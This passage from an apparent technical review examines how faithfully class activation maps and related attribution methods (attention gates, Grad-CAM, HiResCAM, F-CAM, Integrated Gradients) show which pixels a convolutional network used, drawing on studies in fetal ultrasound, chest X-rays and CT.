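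| Top right | 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Bottom left | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Bottom right | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |

The two top locations have the same activations, but the deeper layer responds only on the left, so the left location gets five times the normalised weight of the right one. The weighted sum is 0.83 × 3 + 0.17 × 3 = 3 for the first channel and 1 for the second. Average pooling would give 1.75 and 1.

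An attention gate gives each location one weight and applies it to every channel, whereas Grad-CAM weights whole channels. The gate can therefore separate two locations with the same activations in the middle layer, which Grad-CAM cannot do at that layer.

If the fourth step uses sigmoid weights, they can all be close to 0, so the map can be dark everywhere. Normalised weights always add up to 1 and the lowest is always exactly 0, so the map has a brightest spot even if the image contains nothing of interest.

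### Results on fetal ultrasound

Schlemper and colleagues tested the classifier on frames from 2,694 ultrasound examinations at 18 to 22 weeks of pregnancy. Each frame is labelled as one of 13 standard views, such as the kidneys or the lips, or as background. They trained it on 122,233 frames and tested it on 38,243 from other people. The table compares Sononet with and without gates at three sizes. Precision is the share of a view's detections that are correct, recall is the share of its frames that the network finds, and F1 combines the two.

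| Filters in the first layer | F1 | Precision | Recall | Parameters, millions | Forward pass, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.899 → 0.922 | 0.878 → 0.916 | 0.922 → 0.929 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 1.36 → 1.92 |
| 16 | 0.923 → 0.929 | 0.916 → 0.924 | 0.931 → 0.934 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 1.45 → 1.94 |
| 32 | 0.931 → 0.933 | 0.924 → 0.931 | 0.938 → 0.935 | 2.58 → 2.79 | 2.40 → 2.92 |

The smallest gated network nearly matched a plain one with more than three times as many parameters. But the gates' benefit to F1 shrank from 2.3 points to 0.2 as the networks grew, so they may do little for the accuracy of a large classifier. Most of the improvement was in precision. In the smallest network, precision rose by about 5 points for the kidneys, the face in profile and the spine. Schlemper and colleagues attribute this to the gates suppressing background.

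The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because the gated network's classifier also uses two extra layers. A network that pooled the same layers with equal weights might also have improved. A separate experiment on abdominal CT scans controls better for network size. Adding gates to a U-Net, a network that outlines organs, raised the overlap score for the pancreas from 0.814 to 0.840. A U-Net without gates but with about as many parameters reached only 0.821.

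Schlemper and colleagues found gates less effective at the earliest layers, and suspect that the features there are too simple to distinguish what matters. Anyone using gates therefore still has to choose which layers to put them at.

To measure localisation, they blurred the gate maps of the middle-sized network, removed the weak parts, kept a region that appeared in both maps and drew a box around it. The table shows six of the 13 views.

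| View | Mean overlap with the true box | Boxes with more than 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 0.73 | 92% |
| Abdomen | 0.71 | 96% |
| Heart, four chambers | 0.61 | 76% |
| Lips | 0.42 | 36% |
| Femur | 0.31 | 2% |
| Profile | 0.31 | 0% |

Averaged over all 13 views, 59% of the boxes passed. Schlemper and colleagues warn that this measure is biased, because the gates mark the region that identifies a view, which may be only part of the object. For example, much of a fetus's face is also visible in background frames taken just before the probe reaches the right angle, so that part of the face doesn't help identify the profile view. They add a second measure, which passes a box if its overlap is more than half the best overlap achieved for that view. The profile view scores 80% on this measure, but the standard depends on the method's own results, so a view where every box fits badly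 can still score well.

Neither a low nor a high score is enough to tell whether a map is right about the network. A low-scoring map that marks only the tip of the nose could accurately show how the network recognises a profile. Speed is a more certain advantage, because the maps are computed during the forward pass and need no gradients. This matters when a doctor is watching a live scan.

### Gate maps, Grad-CAM and radiologists' gaze

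In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods for chest x-rays*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared gate maps with eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays. They turned each reading into a heatmap of where the radiologist's gaze rested, weighted by how long it stayed there.

They trained a version of Sononet to predict 14 labels from chest X-rays, five times with gates like those of Schlemper and colleagues and five times without. The gates did not improve accuracy. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, averaged 0.774 without gates and 0.769 with them.

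A simple correlation between the maps and the gaze was a poor measure. Radiologists look mostly at the lungs, so a plain outline of the lungs scored as well as another radiologist's gaze. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore aligned the lungs across all the X-rays, averaged the gaze, and subtracted each map's correlation with that average from its correlation with the gaze on its own X-ray. A positive score means the map resembles how radiologists looked at that X-ray more than how they look at X-rays in general. The Grad-CAM maps in the table are averages over the 14 labels.

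| Map | Correlation with gaze | After subtracting the correlation with average gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, network without gates | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |
| First gate's map | 0.254 | −0.032 |
| Second gate's map | 0.359 | −0.007 |

On the corrected measure, Grad-CAM on the gated network did as well as another radiologist, and the gates' own maps did worse. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues see this as an advantage of gated networks, but the evidence is thin. Grad-CAM's score of 0.029 is barely above zero, and its 95% confidence interval, from 0.002 to 0.055, overlaps with that of the second gate's map. Without the correction, the network without gates had the best map. Grad-CAM also used more layers in the gated network, combining the two gated layers with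 the last one, so either the finer layers or the gates could explain the gain.

Gaze is also a doubtful standard for an explanation. A radiologist looks at many places to rule things out, while a network may decide from one spot. For each network, the Grad-CAM map that best matched gaze was an equal average over all 14 labels, including those absent from the image. The match was closer on X-rays that most of the radiologists judged abnormal. Grad-CAM on the gated network scored 0.045 on these and −0.047 on normal ones. The radiologists also agreed with one another more on the abnormal X-rays.

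### Disputes over gate weights as explanations

Schlemper and colleagues hope that gates will support explainable AI, since the map is part of the network's calculation. Critics can accept this and still object that a gate weight shows how much the network lets through at a location, but not how the network uses what it lets through.

In the 2 by 2 example, suppose the final layer gives the two pooled numbers weights of 2 and −1 for "kidneys" and −1 and 2 for "spine". The top left location then adds 0.83 × (2 × 3 − 1) = 4.2 to the "kidneys" score and subtracts 0.8 from the "spine" score, but it is equally bright in the gate map for both scores. The bottom right location would have added to the "spine" score, but its gate weight of 0 removes that contribution. The map is dark there, even though closing the gate helped "kidneys" get the higher score.

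One can answer this objection by including the final layer's weights in the map:

$$M^c_i = \alpha_i \sum_k w^c_k \, x_{i,k}$$

Here $w^c_k$ is the weight from channel *k* of the pooled list to class *c*. The map's cells sum exactly to the gated path's contribution to the class score, as in CAM, but on the finer grid of the middle layer. This map depends on the class, but the gate weights are then only part of the explanation.

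Even the position of a bright spot can be arbitrary. The two top locations in the example have the same activations, so swapping their weights would reverse the map without changing the pooled numbers, 3 and 1, or the network's answer.

A dark spot isn't conclusive either, because a location with a weight of 0 can still affect the class score through the last convolutional layer. The gating signal comes from that layer, so the middle layer's activations must reach it without passing through the gate.

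In a master's thesis, *CNNs, LSTMs, and Attention Networks for Pathology Detection in Medical Data*, Vogt (2018) trained a 17-layer convolutional network on 8,528 heart recordings. She put a gate at the 13th layer, which had 492 positions in time, compared with 63 at the last layer. When one classifier received the pooled numbers from both layers, the network bypassed the gated path and the gate maps came out "empty". When Vogt gave each path its own classifier and averaged their scores, F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.83 without a gate, a difference well within the variation between test runs. The maps then picked out single heartbeats in some recordings, but they often had no bright spots for the mixed class of "other" rhythms. Vogt judged them harder to interpret than ordinary CAMs. The maps could be empty because she used sigmoid weights, which can all be low. Normalised weights would have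 produced a bright spot even on a path that the classifier ignored.

For a given image, a single gate also produces the same map for every class, because nothing in the formula for $\alpha_i$ depends on the class. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, a useful gate has to let both through. Schlemper and colleagues suggest using several gates per layer, and in their CT experiments each gate came to highlight a particular subset of organs. *Attention-guided classification and tumor localization of combined hepatocellular-cholangiocarcinoma* (2026) reports a related design for liver tumours that mix two types of cancer, with a separate branch and attention map for each type. Its F1 was 0.834, lower than the 0.880 of the best single-branch model.

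Designers of related modules do not always treat the weights as an explanation either. In *CBAM* (2018), Woo, Park and colleagues introduced the CBAM module, which computes a weight for each channel and then one for each location, using only the layer's own activations. It lowered a 50-layer ResNet's error on ImageNet from 24.6% to 22.7%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the channel weights, and adding the location weights lowered the error by only 0.14 points. Woo and colleagues used Grad-CAM, instead of the module's own map, to show where the network found its evidence. Newer work doesn't always use such modules to recover detail. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) places CBAM only after the last convolutional layer, to avoid disturbing the pretrained filters in earlier layers, so its location weights are as coarse as a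 CAM.

### Recent tests of attention maps

Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, tested more directly how well an attention gate works as an explanation. Distal myopathy is a group of muscle diseases that show up on MRI scans. Their network uses an attention gate to join two branches, a ResNet with a 7×7 grid for context and a BagNet with a 14×14 grid for local detail. Only five of their 1,371 images had an expert's outline of the diseased muscle, so they also used a public set of breast ultrasound images in which every lesion is outlined.

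They measured how well the maps matched the outlines, removed the highlighted pixels step by step, and asked seven radiologists for their opinions. They report that the gate gave better accuracy and more precise maps than the other ways of joining the branches. But the measurements and the radiologists' comments showed lasting gaps in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also warn against relying on how well a map matches an expert's outline, because an explanation should reflect the network's decision process, which may differ from the expert's.

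That difference is likely when a network learns from image labels alone. *Learning To Focus* (2026) points out that such a network's attention concentrates on whatever correlates with the label, whether or not it makes anatomical sense. Someone checking for shortcuts would want the map to show this, while someone who wants a reliable diagnosis would rather prevent it, for instance by training the attention to match outlines.

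Such training can improve more than the map's appearance. In the insertion and deletion tests of *CAMAL* (2026), attention trained with object outlines did better than attention from ordinary training or an earlier method of supervision. In the liver study, supervised attention was more concentrated on the tumours, but F1 dropped slightly, from 0.880 to 0.872.

Attention maps have done well in tests on transformers, which pass information between locations mainly by attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small transformer's attention had a deletion score less than half that of Grad-CAM on convolutional networks (lower is better). But each map was tested on its own network, and some networks may lose confidence faster no matter which pixels are removed. A transformer's attention is also much harder to bypass than a gate on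 a side path, so the result is weak evidence about gates.

Another objection to all of these designs is that a gated network is a different network from the one someone may want to explain. If a classifier already in use at a hospital makes a strange mistake, training a new one with gates won't reveal the cause, and the new one may not even make the same mistake. The objection is much weaker before a classifier goes into use, because the designers can still choose a gated network and explain that one.

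### Dilated convolution in place of stride

Yu and colleagues keep the grid large up to the last layer. A ResNet shrinks a 224-pixel image to 7 cells a side, partly by using a stride of 2 at the start of its fourth and fifth groups of layers. Removing these two strides leaves 28 cells a side. On its own, this would shrink the receptive fields of later layers, because their filters would combine cells that lie closer together in the image.

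Dilated convolution restores the receptive field by spacing out the filter's weights. An ordinary filter three cells wide, centred on cell 5 of a row, covers cells 4, 5 and 6. With a dilation of 2 it covers cells 3, 5 and 7, and with a dilation of 4 it covers cells 1, 5 and 9. Yu and colleagues use a dilation of 2 after the first removed stride and 4 after the second. The filter is still three weights wide, so the number of parameters in the network doesn't change.

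The dilated networks were also more accurate. On ImageNet, the error fell from 30.4% to 28.0% with 18 layers, from 27.7% to 24.8% with 34 layers and from 24.0% to 22.9% with 50 layers. This is a clear improvement over the networks of Zhou and colleagues, who had to remove layers to get a grid with 14 cells a side and lost some accuracy. A dilated ResNet still meets the condition for CAM, so its last layer gives a class map with 28 cells a side without further training. Yu and colleagues get this map by applying the linear layer at each cell and converting the scores to probabilities.

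The main drawback is the extra computation. The fifth group of layers has to process and store 16 times as many cells as in the original ResNet, and the fourth group four times as many. *High-Resolution Semantic Labeling with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) warns that dilated networks could become impractical on the graphics cards of the time even at moderate sizes. Yu and colleagues stopped at 28 cells a side for similar reasons.

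Dilation can also leave a grid pattern in the maps. If a single cell is active, a filter with a dilation of 2 responds at every other cell around it. Yu and colleagues reduced the pattern by replacing an early maximum pooling layer with convolutions, adding layers with less dilation at the end, and removing the shortcuts around those added layers. In the 18-layer network, these changes lowered the error further, to 24.9%, but increased the parameters from 11.7 to 21.1 million. They report that the resulting 26-layer network located objects better than a 50-layer network that still had the pattern.

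A finer grid doesn't make each cell more selective. The receptive fields are as wide as before and overlap more, because neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart instead of 32.

In principle, dilation could also answer the objection that the map explains a different network. If the original weights are copied over, every fourth cell in each direction of the new last grid keeps its value from the old network, and the cells between them are the ones the strides skipped. The class score would still change somewhat, because it would average 784 cells instead of 49. Yu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so their results don't show how good a map made with copied weights would be.

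### F-CAM's trained decoder

F-CAM leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. Belharbi and colleagues train a classifier, freeze it, and then train a second network, called a decoder, to enlarge the classifier's attribution map. The decoder takes activations from several layers of the classifier and produces two maps at full image size, one for the object and one for the background.

The decoder learns without hand-drawn outlines, using provisional labels from the classifier's coarse map. The map's brightest pixels count as object and its darkest as background. Each training step uses only one randomly chosen pixel of each kind, so that the decoder doesn't copy the coarse map's mistakes. A second term in the training loss encourages neighbouring pixels of similar colour to get the same label. A third term favours large object and background regions, because coarse maps tend to cover only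 the most distinctive part of an object.

Belharbi and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 kinds of bird and on OpenImages, a more varied collection with 100 classes. For the birds, the score is the share of predicted boxes that overlap the true box by at least half, whether or not the network named the bird correctly. For OpenImages, the score measures how well the map separates object pixels from the rest across all thresholds. The figures are averages over three classifiers: VGG16, Inception and a 50-layer ResNet.

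| Map | Birds | Birds, with decoder | OpenImages | OpenImages, with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.9% | 86.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.2% | 87.4% | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| LayerCAM | 78.6% | 89.7% | 61.3% | 64.8% |

These are large gains, although a blob placed at the centre of every picture scores 59.7% on the birds. The decoder adds about 9 million parameters to the ResNet's 24 million, and 23 million to VGG16's 20 million. Producing a map with the ResNet takes 18.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 for plain CAM and 27.8 for Grad-CAM.

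Resolution probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The classifiers in the timing comparison had final grids of 28 × 28 cells, so their maps were already much finer than the usual 7 × 7. With CAM on the birds, training on the provisional labels alone raised the score from 63.9% to 79.8%. The colour and size terms together added another 6.7 points, and these terms describe what objects generally look like, regardless of how the classifier reached its answer.

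F-CAM is therefore more convincing as a way to find objects than as an explanation. If a classifier relied on a white square in the corner, as Birchfield's did, the coarse map might mark the square, but the size term would push the decoder to mark a larger area. The decoder also can't correct a coarse map that misses the object. Belharbi and colleagues show such failures and trace them to the provisional labels, which train the decoder to mark the wrong place.

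## Does a bright region mark pixels the network used?

Reading a heatmap over a photograph means assuming that the head used the bright cells and that the pixels under those cells made them active. Either assumption can be false while the other is true. The map may brighten a cell that the head did not use, or the head may use a cell that was active because of pixels some distance away.

### Where a cell's activation comes from

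Each cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, but an attribution map computed at that layer shows the cell as a patch 16 pixels wide. This is reasonable only if the pixels near the centre of the receptive field matter most.

Luo and colleagues measured this by starting a backward pass from a single cell instead of a class score. They set the gradient to 1 at the central cell of the output grid and to 0 at all the others, then passed it back to the image. The gradient at each pixel is the rate at which the central cell's activation changes with that pixel's value. It depends on the weights and usually on the image too, so in their simulations they averaged over many random networks and inputs.

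The shape of the result depends on how many routes connect each pixel to the cell. In a single row of pixels, with filters three cells wide, every weight equal to 1 and no ReLU, one layer gives the cell one route to each of three pixels. Two layers give 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to five pixels, and three layers give 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to seven. With three layers, the middle pixel has 7 of the 27 routes and each end pixel has one. On a two-dimensional grid the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 times as many routes as a corner pixel.

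Adding up independent random steps gives the same proportions, so by the central limit theorem they approach a Gaussian as the layers increase. For *n* layers of filters *k* cells wide with equal weights, Luo and colleagues derive its standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

Thirteen layers of 3-wide filters have a full receptive field 27 pixels wide. The effective receptive field has a standard deviation of 2.9 pixels, so a band of two standard deviations either side of the centre is about 12 pixels wide. With 100 layers, the full field is 201 pixels wide and the band is only 33 pixels wide. The full field grows in proportion to depth, while the effective receptive field grows in proportion to the square root of depth.

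The proof depends on conditions that trained networks don't meet, such as the same non-negative weights in every layer. It extends to random weights, and to ReLU if we assume that which units are switched off is independent of the weights. In simulations, the effective receptive field grew with depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Replacing three of 15 ordinary convolutions with strided or dilated ones widened it. According to the paper's analysis, the shortcuts in a ResNet make it narrower.

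Their measurements on a trained network are more relevant to heatmaps. They trained a ResNet to label every part of a street scene. Its final cells were 16 pixels apart, as in VGG16, and its full field was 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 after.

This only partly justifies the patch, which is in the right place but much too small. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7% of the full field, so most of the field has little influence, but the circle is still nine times as wide as the patch. If the influence is Gaussian and the 150 pixels span two standard deviations either side of the centre, only about 3% of the influence comes from the 16 by 16 pixels under the cell.

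The Gaussian is also an average, whereas a heatmap describes one image. A particular cell may be active because of a dog's ear 60 pixels from its centre, even if cells in that layer usually depend more on the pixels directly beneath them.

### What stretching adds, especially near the border

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) consider upsampling acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. This is a good reason to trust a bright region's rough position, but not its outline.

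Suppose two neighbouring cells, with centres 16 pixels apart, have values of 6 and −4. Plotting code usually sets the negative value to zero and then interpolates, so the brightness fades to zero at the centre of the second cell. If the code interpolates first and then sets negative values to zero, the brightness reaches zero after 9.6 pixels. The network's calculation is the same in both cases, so the edge of the bright region depends on a choice in the plotting code.

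Cells near the border are also affected by padding, which makes up 71% of a corner cell's receptive field in VGG16. Early filters can respond to the boundary between the image and the padding as if it were an edge, so a border cell may be active partly because of something that isn't in the image.

Leaving out the padding causes a different error, which a CT study may illustrate. In *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, Dalena, Scagni and colleagues (2026) trained a small three-dimensional network to distinguish patients with chronic sinus inflammation and polyps, patients with the inflammation but no polyps, and patients with neither. They computed maps at the last convolutional layer with HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient by activation, and stretched them to the size of the scan. In 38 of the 155 test scans, the brightest point lay outside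 the patient, and on average 41% of the positive attribution fell in the surrounding air.

The network's reported parameter count, 69,667, is consistent with a final grid of 6 cells per side and no padding. Each cell has a receptive field 58 voxels wide, and neighbouring fields are centred 16 voxels apart. Along each axis of a scan 150 voxels wide, the first field is centred at voxel 29 and the last at voxel 109. Spreading the six cells evenly over 150 voxels instead puts the first at 12.5 and the last at 137.5. If Dalena and colleagues stretched the maps this way, they shifted these two cells outwards by 17 and 28 millimetres, which could easily move a bright spot from the face into the air.

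Misplacement cannot be the whole explanation, because the brightest point was outside the patient in only 3 of 79 scans of patients without the disease, compared with 16 of 45 with inflammation but no polyps and 19 of 31 with polyps. Something must have made the outer cells more important for the patients with the disease. Dalena and colleagues suspect differences in how the scans were taken or framed, which would be a shortcut like Birchfield's white square. Testing this would first require drawing each cell at the location of its receptive field.

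### Averaging can brighten a cell that lowered the score

Even with every cell in its proper place, a map can be wrong about which cells the head relied on. Draelos and Carin trace this error to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients and propose HiResCAM to correct it. Their proof has two conditions: the target must be the last convolutional layer, and the head must be a single fully connected layer. Such a head has a separate weight for every channel at every location, so the class score is

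$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} \, A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_{k,ij}$. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient and sums over the channels, so its map shows exactly what each location *ij* adds to the score. A positive cell raised the score, and a negative one lowered it. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's weights with their mean, so its map no longer shows how much each location contributed.

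A layer with one channel and two cells is enough to show the difference:

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 |
| Weight for the class | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | −4 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 4 |

The mean weight is 1, so the Grad-CAM map equals the activations and is brightest on the right, where the evidence counted against the class. If the right cell had a weight of 0, the head could not use it. The mean weight would then be 1.5, and the map would still be brighter on the right, with a value of 6 compared with 3 on the left.

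Global average pooling gives every location the same weight, so the criticism doesn't apply to the last layer of an ordinary ResNet or DenseNet. For their experiments, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of these networks without the pooling.

With several fully connected layers, as in VGG16, HiResCAM loses the guarantee too. Suppose the score is ReLU(*a* − 2) + ReLU(2 − *a*), which a head with two layers can compute. If the activation *a* is 3, the score is 1, the gradient is 1 and HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 3. But setting the activation to zero would raise the score to 2, so the bright cell was lowering the score. A weaker property holds with any head and at any layer. If a cell has no route to the score, its gradient is zero, and so is the product of its gradient and activation.

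Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC photographs by measuring each map's distance from the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, but this isn't independent evidence, because they prove that the true contributions are the HiResCAM map. The comparison does show that Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes.

Grad-CAM outlined objects better than HiResCAM. Its overlap with the true outlines was 31.8% on the ResNet and 29.4% on the DenseNet, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed paid online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. The workers, who did not know which method had produced which map, found Grad-CAM's bright regions bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes.

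So the map that looks right can be the one that is wrong about which pixels the network used. Like Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, Draelos and Carin warn against judging an explanation by its overlap with an object's outline, since a classifier may recognise a train by the tracks. They add that only a proof can show that a method is faithful. That seems too strong, since one can also build a network that cannot use part of an image and check whether a map marks that part.

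### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did this, first in theory and then with a trained network. Their theoretical network has one convolutional layer with *V* filters, followed by ReLU, maximum pooling and a single linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew the other weights and the filters at random from a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location is at least

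$$\frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert$$

Here *h* × *w* is the size of the grid before pooling and *h′* × *w′* is its size afterwards. The last factor is the length of *m*, the list of pixel values under the filter at that location. The bound is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, including in the lower half, which doesn't affect the score.

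The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM keeps the unused half dark, but it gives little idea of how bright that half would be in a trained network. It assumes random weights, so a channel's mean gradient is as likely to be negative as positive, and the weighted sum of the channels averages zero. The expected value is positive only because Grad-CAM then sets negative sums to zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name the restriction to untrained networks as the analysis's main limitation, though they cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training.

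The experiment used a modified VGG16 with the last pooling layer removed, so that the first fully connected layer takes in a 14 by 14 grid. That layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid were fixed at zero. The receptive fields of the lowest remaining row end at pixel 170, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the score. After training on ImageNet, the network's top guess was correct for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the fixed zeros, so it was still a reasonably good classifier.

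They then made two sets of 100 images, one for each of 100 kinds of animal, with an animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip:

- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class.
- STACK-GEN uses an image generator, DALL·E 3, to draw one animal stacked on top of another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cropped the pictures so that one animal was mostly in the strip.

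Their measure is the square root of the sum of squared brightness in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives it as a percentage, but this is not the strip's share of the total brightness. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, and the correct score is 0.

| Method | How it weights the activation maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with the map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
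| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when the channel is removed | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | Weights tuned to raise the score of the masked image | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
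| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for every cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every method with one weight per channel marked the strip. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so the problem comes from applying one weight to a whole activation map, regardless of how that weight is calculated. If a channel responds to fur and gets a high weight because of the visible animal, the attribution map also highlights the hidden animal's fur.

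A map with Grad-CAM's average score of 22.7% has about 5% of its squared brightness in the strip, so most of the map is elsewhere. The test was also hard because the strip always held an animal of the class being explained. The error would probably be smaller in an ordinary photograph with grass at the bottom. No such block can exist in a network that averages over all locations before its first fully connected layer. The experiment shows that the error can still occur in a realistic network after training, but not how often it misleads people in practice.

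HiResCAM scored 0 because it multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, and that gradient is 0 in the blocked cells, which cannot affect the class score. This explanation doesn't depend on Draelos and Carin's proof, which doesn't cover a network with three fully connected layers. LayerCAM uses the same multiplication, so it would also have to score 0, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test it and list it as future work.

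But HiResCAM's maps had the opposite error. They were completely dark from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, although rows 89 to 170 could affect the score. HiResCAM was right to show the cells drawn over those rows as dark, because those cells are blocked from the head, but the pixels there still reach the head through the wide receptive fields of the cells above.

Most of those 82 rows may not have mattered much. If the effective field were the same fraction of the full field as in Luo and colleagues' trained network, it would be about 58 pixels wide and end near pixel 101. But training with the block in place could have widened the effective field, because moving information upwards from the lower part of the image could have improved the network's predictions.

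### Later tests of Grad-CAM against HiResCAM

Dalena and colleagues encountered the averaging problem in a network not designed to expose it. They first tried Grad-CAM, which produced a usable map in only 1 of 30 trial cases because positive and negative gradients cancelled when averaged. HiResCAM gave a usable map in all 155 test cases. "Usable" here means only that the values were finite and not practically all zero. Their network has two fully connected layers, so HiResCAM's guarantee about contributions does not cover these maps. The bright spots in the air show that a usable map may prove little about which pixels the network used.

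The problem also affects networks that label every pixel. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that Seg-Grad-CAM, the version of Grad-CAM for such networks, still averages gradients, and proposes a version that uses HiResCAM's product instead. Averaging seems especially unsuitable here. When a map is meant to explain why the network labelled a few pixels as a tumour, for example, cells far from those pixels may have gradients of zero, but the mean would still brighten them.

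Some comparisons find hardly any difference between the two methods. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) turns malicious programs into images and classifies them with a network called MobileNetV2. For two samples, the methods produce very similar maps. MobileNetV2 normally ends in global average pooling, which should make the two maps match at the last convolutional layer, even if several fully connected layers follow. Their similarity would then result from the network's design and would not be evidence that Grad-CAM is safe in other networks.

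Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that could guarantee, for any network and any layer, class-specific maps of only the locations the network used. The 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* still reports that no single way of weighting activations guarantees faithfulness and high resolution while also requiring little computation and working on any model.

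### Which errors depend on the layer

Some of these errors come from the choice of target layer and others from how a method weights the activations, so changing the layer does not fix the weighting errors, or vice versa. The table compares moving to an earlier layer with giving each cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does.

| Error | Effect of an earlier target layer | Effect of a weight for each cell |
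|---|---|---|
| Pixels outside the patch made the cell active | Smaller | None |
| Interpolation blurs the edges of bright regions | Smaller if the grid is finer | None |
| Stretching an unpadded grid moves cells outwards | Smaller | None |
| The map marks a cell that the head cannot use | Not removed, and averaging may do more harm | Removed |
| The product misjudges what removing a cell would do | Usually larger | None |

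In the blocked VGG16, the two remedies could be combined by applying HiResCAM at the end of the third block, where cells are 4 pixels apart and their receptive fields are 40 pixels wide. The lowest cells with a route to the score are centred at pixel 150, so the stretched map could be bright down to pixel 154. Only 16 rows of usable pixels would have to be dark, instead of 82, and the unusable strip would still be completely dark. Grad-CAM at the same layer could still mark the strip. However, using the earlier layer puts six more convolutional layers in the head, each with a ReLU, which make a cell's value a less reliable guide to how the score would change if the cell were removed.

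## Do attribution methods differ, or only the layers they are applied to?

Each cell of an attribution map computed for the input image is a pixel, so there is no need to work out which pixels made a cell active. Such a map also explains the whole network. A map from VGG16's last convolutional layer leaves thirteen convolutional layers unexplained, even if it explains the head exactly.

### Integrated Gradients and the case for the input

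The simplest map of this kind multiplies each pixel by its gradient, but a gradient only describes how the network behaves close to the current image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem using a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) from a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, although raising it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

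Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image *x′*, usually a black one, and gradually fades in the real image *x*. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. This always works out, because the values add up to the change in the score from the baseline:

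$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total.

Completeness alone doesn't favour the input over other layers. Integrated Gradients can also start from zero activations at a middle layer, as De Santis and colleagues did with their concepts, and its values then add up to the change in the score from that starting point. A stronger argument for the input is that Integrated Gradients gives the same map at the image for any two networks that compute the same function, whereas a map from a middle layer depends on how the network does the calculation. At the image, Integrated Gradients also assigns exactly zero to any pixel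 that the function doesn't depend on.

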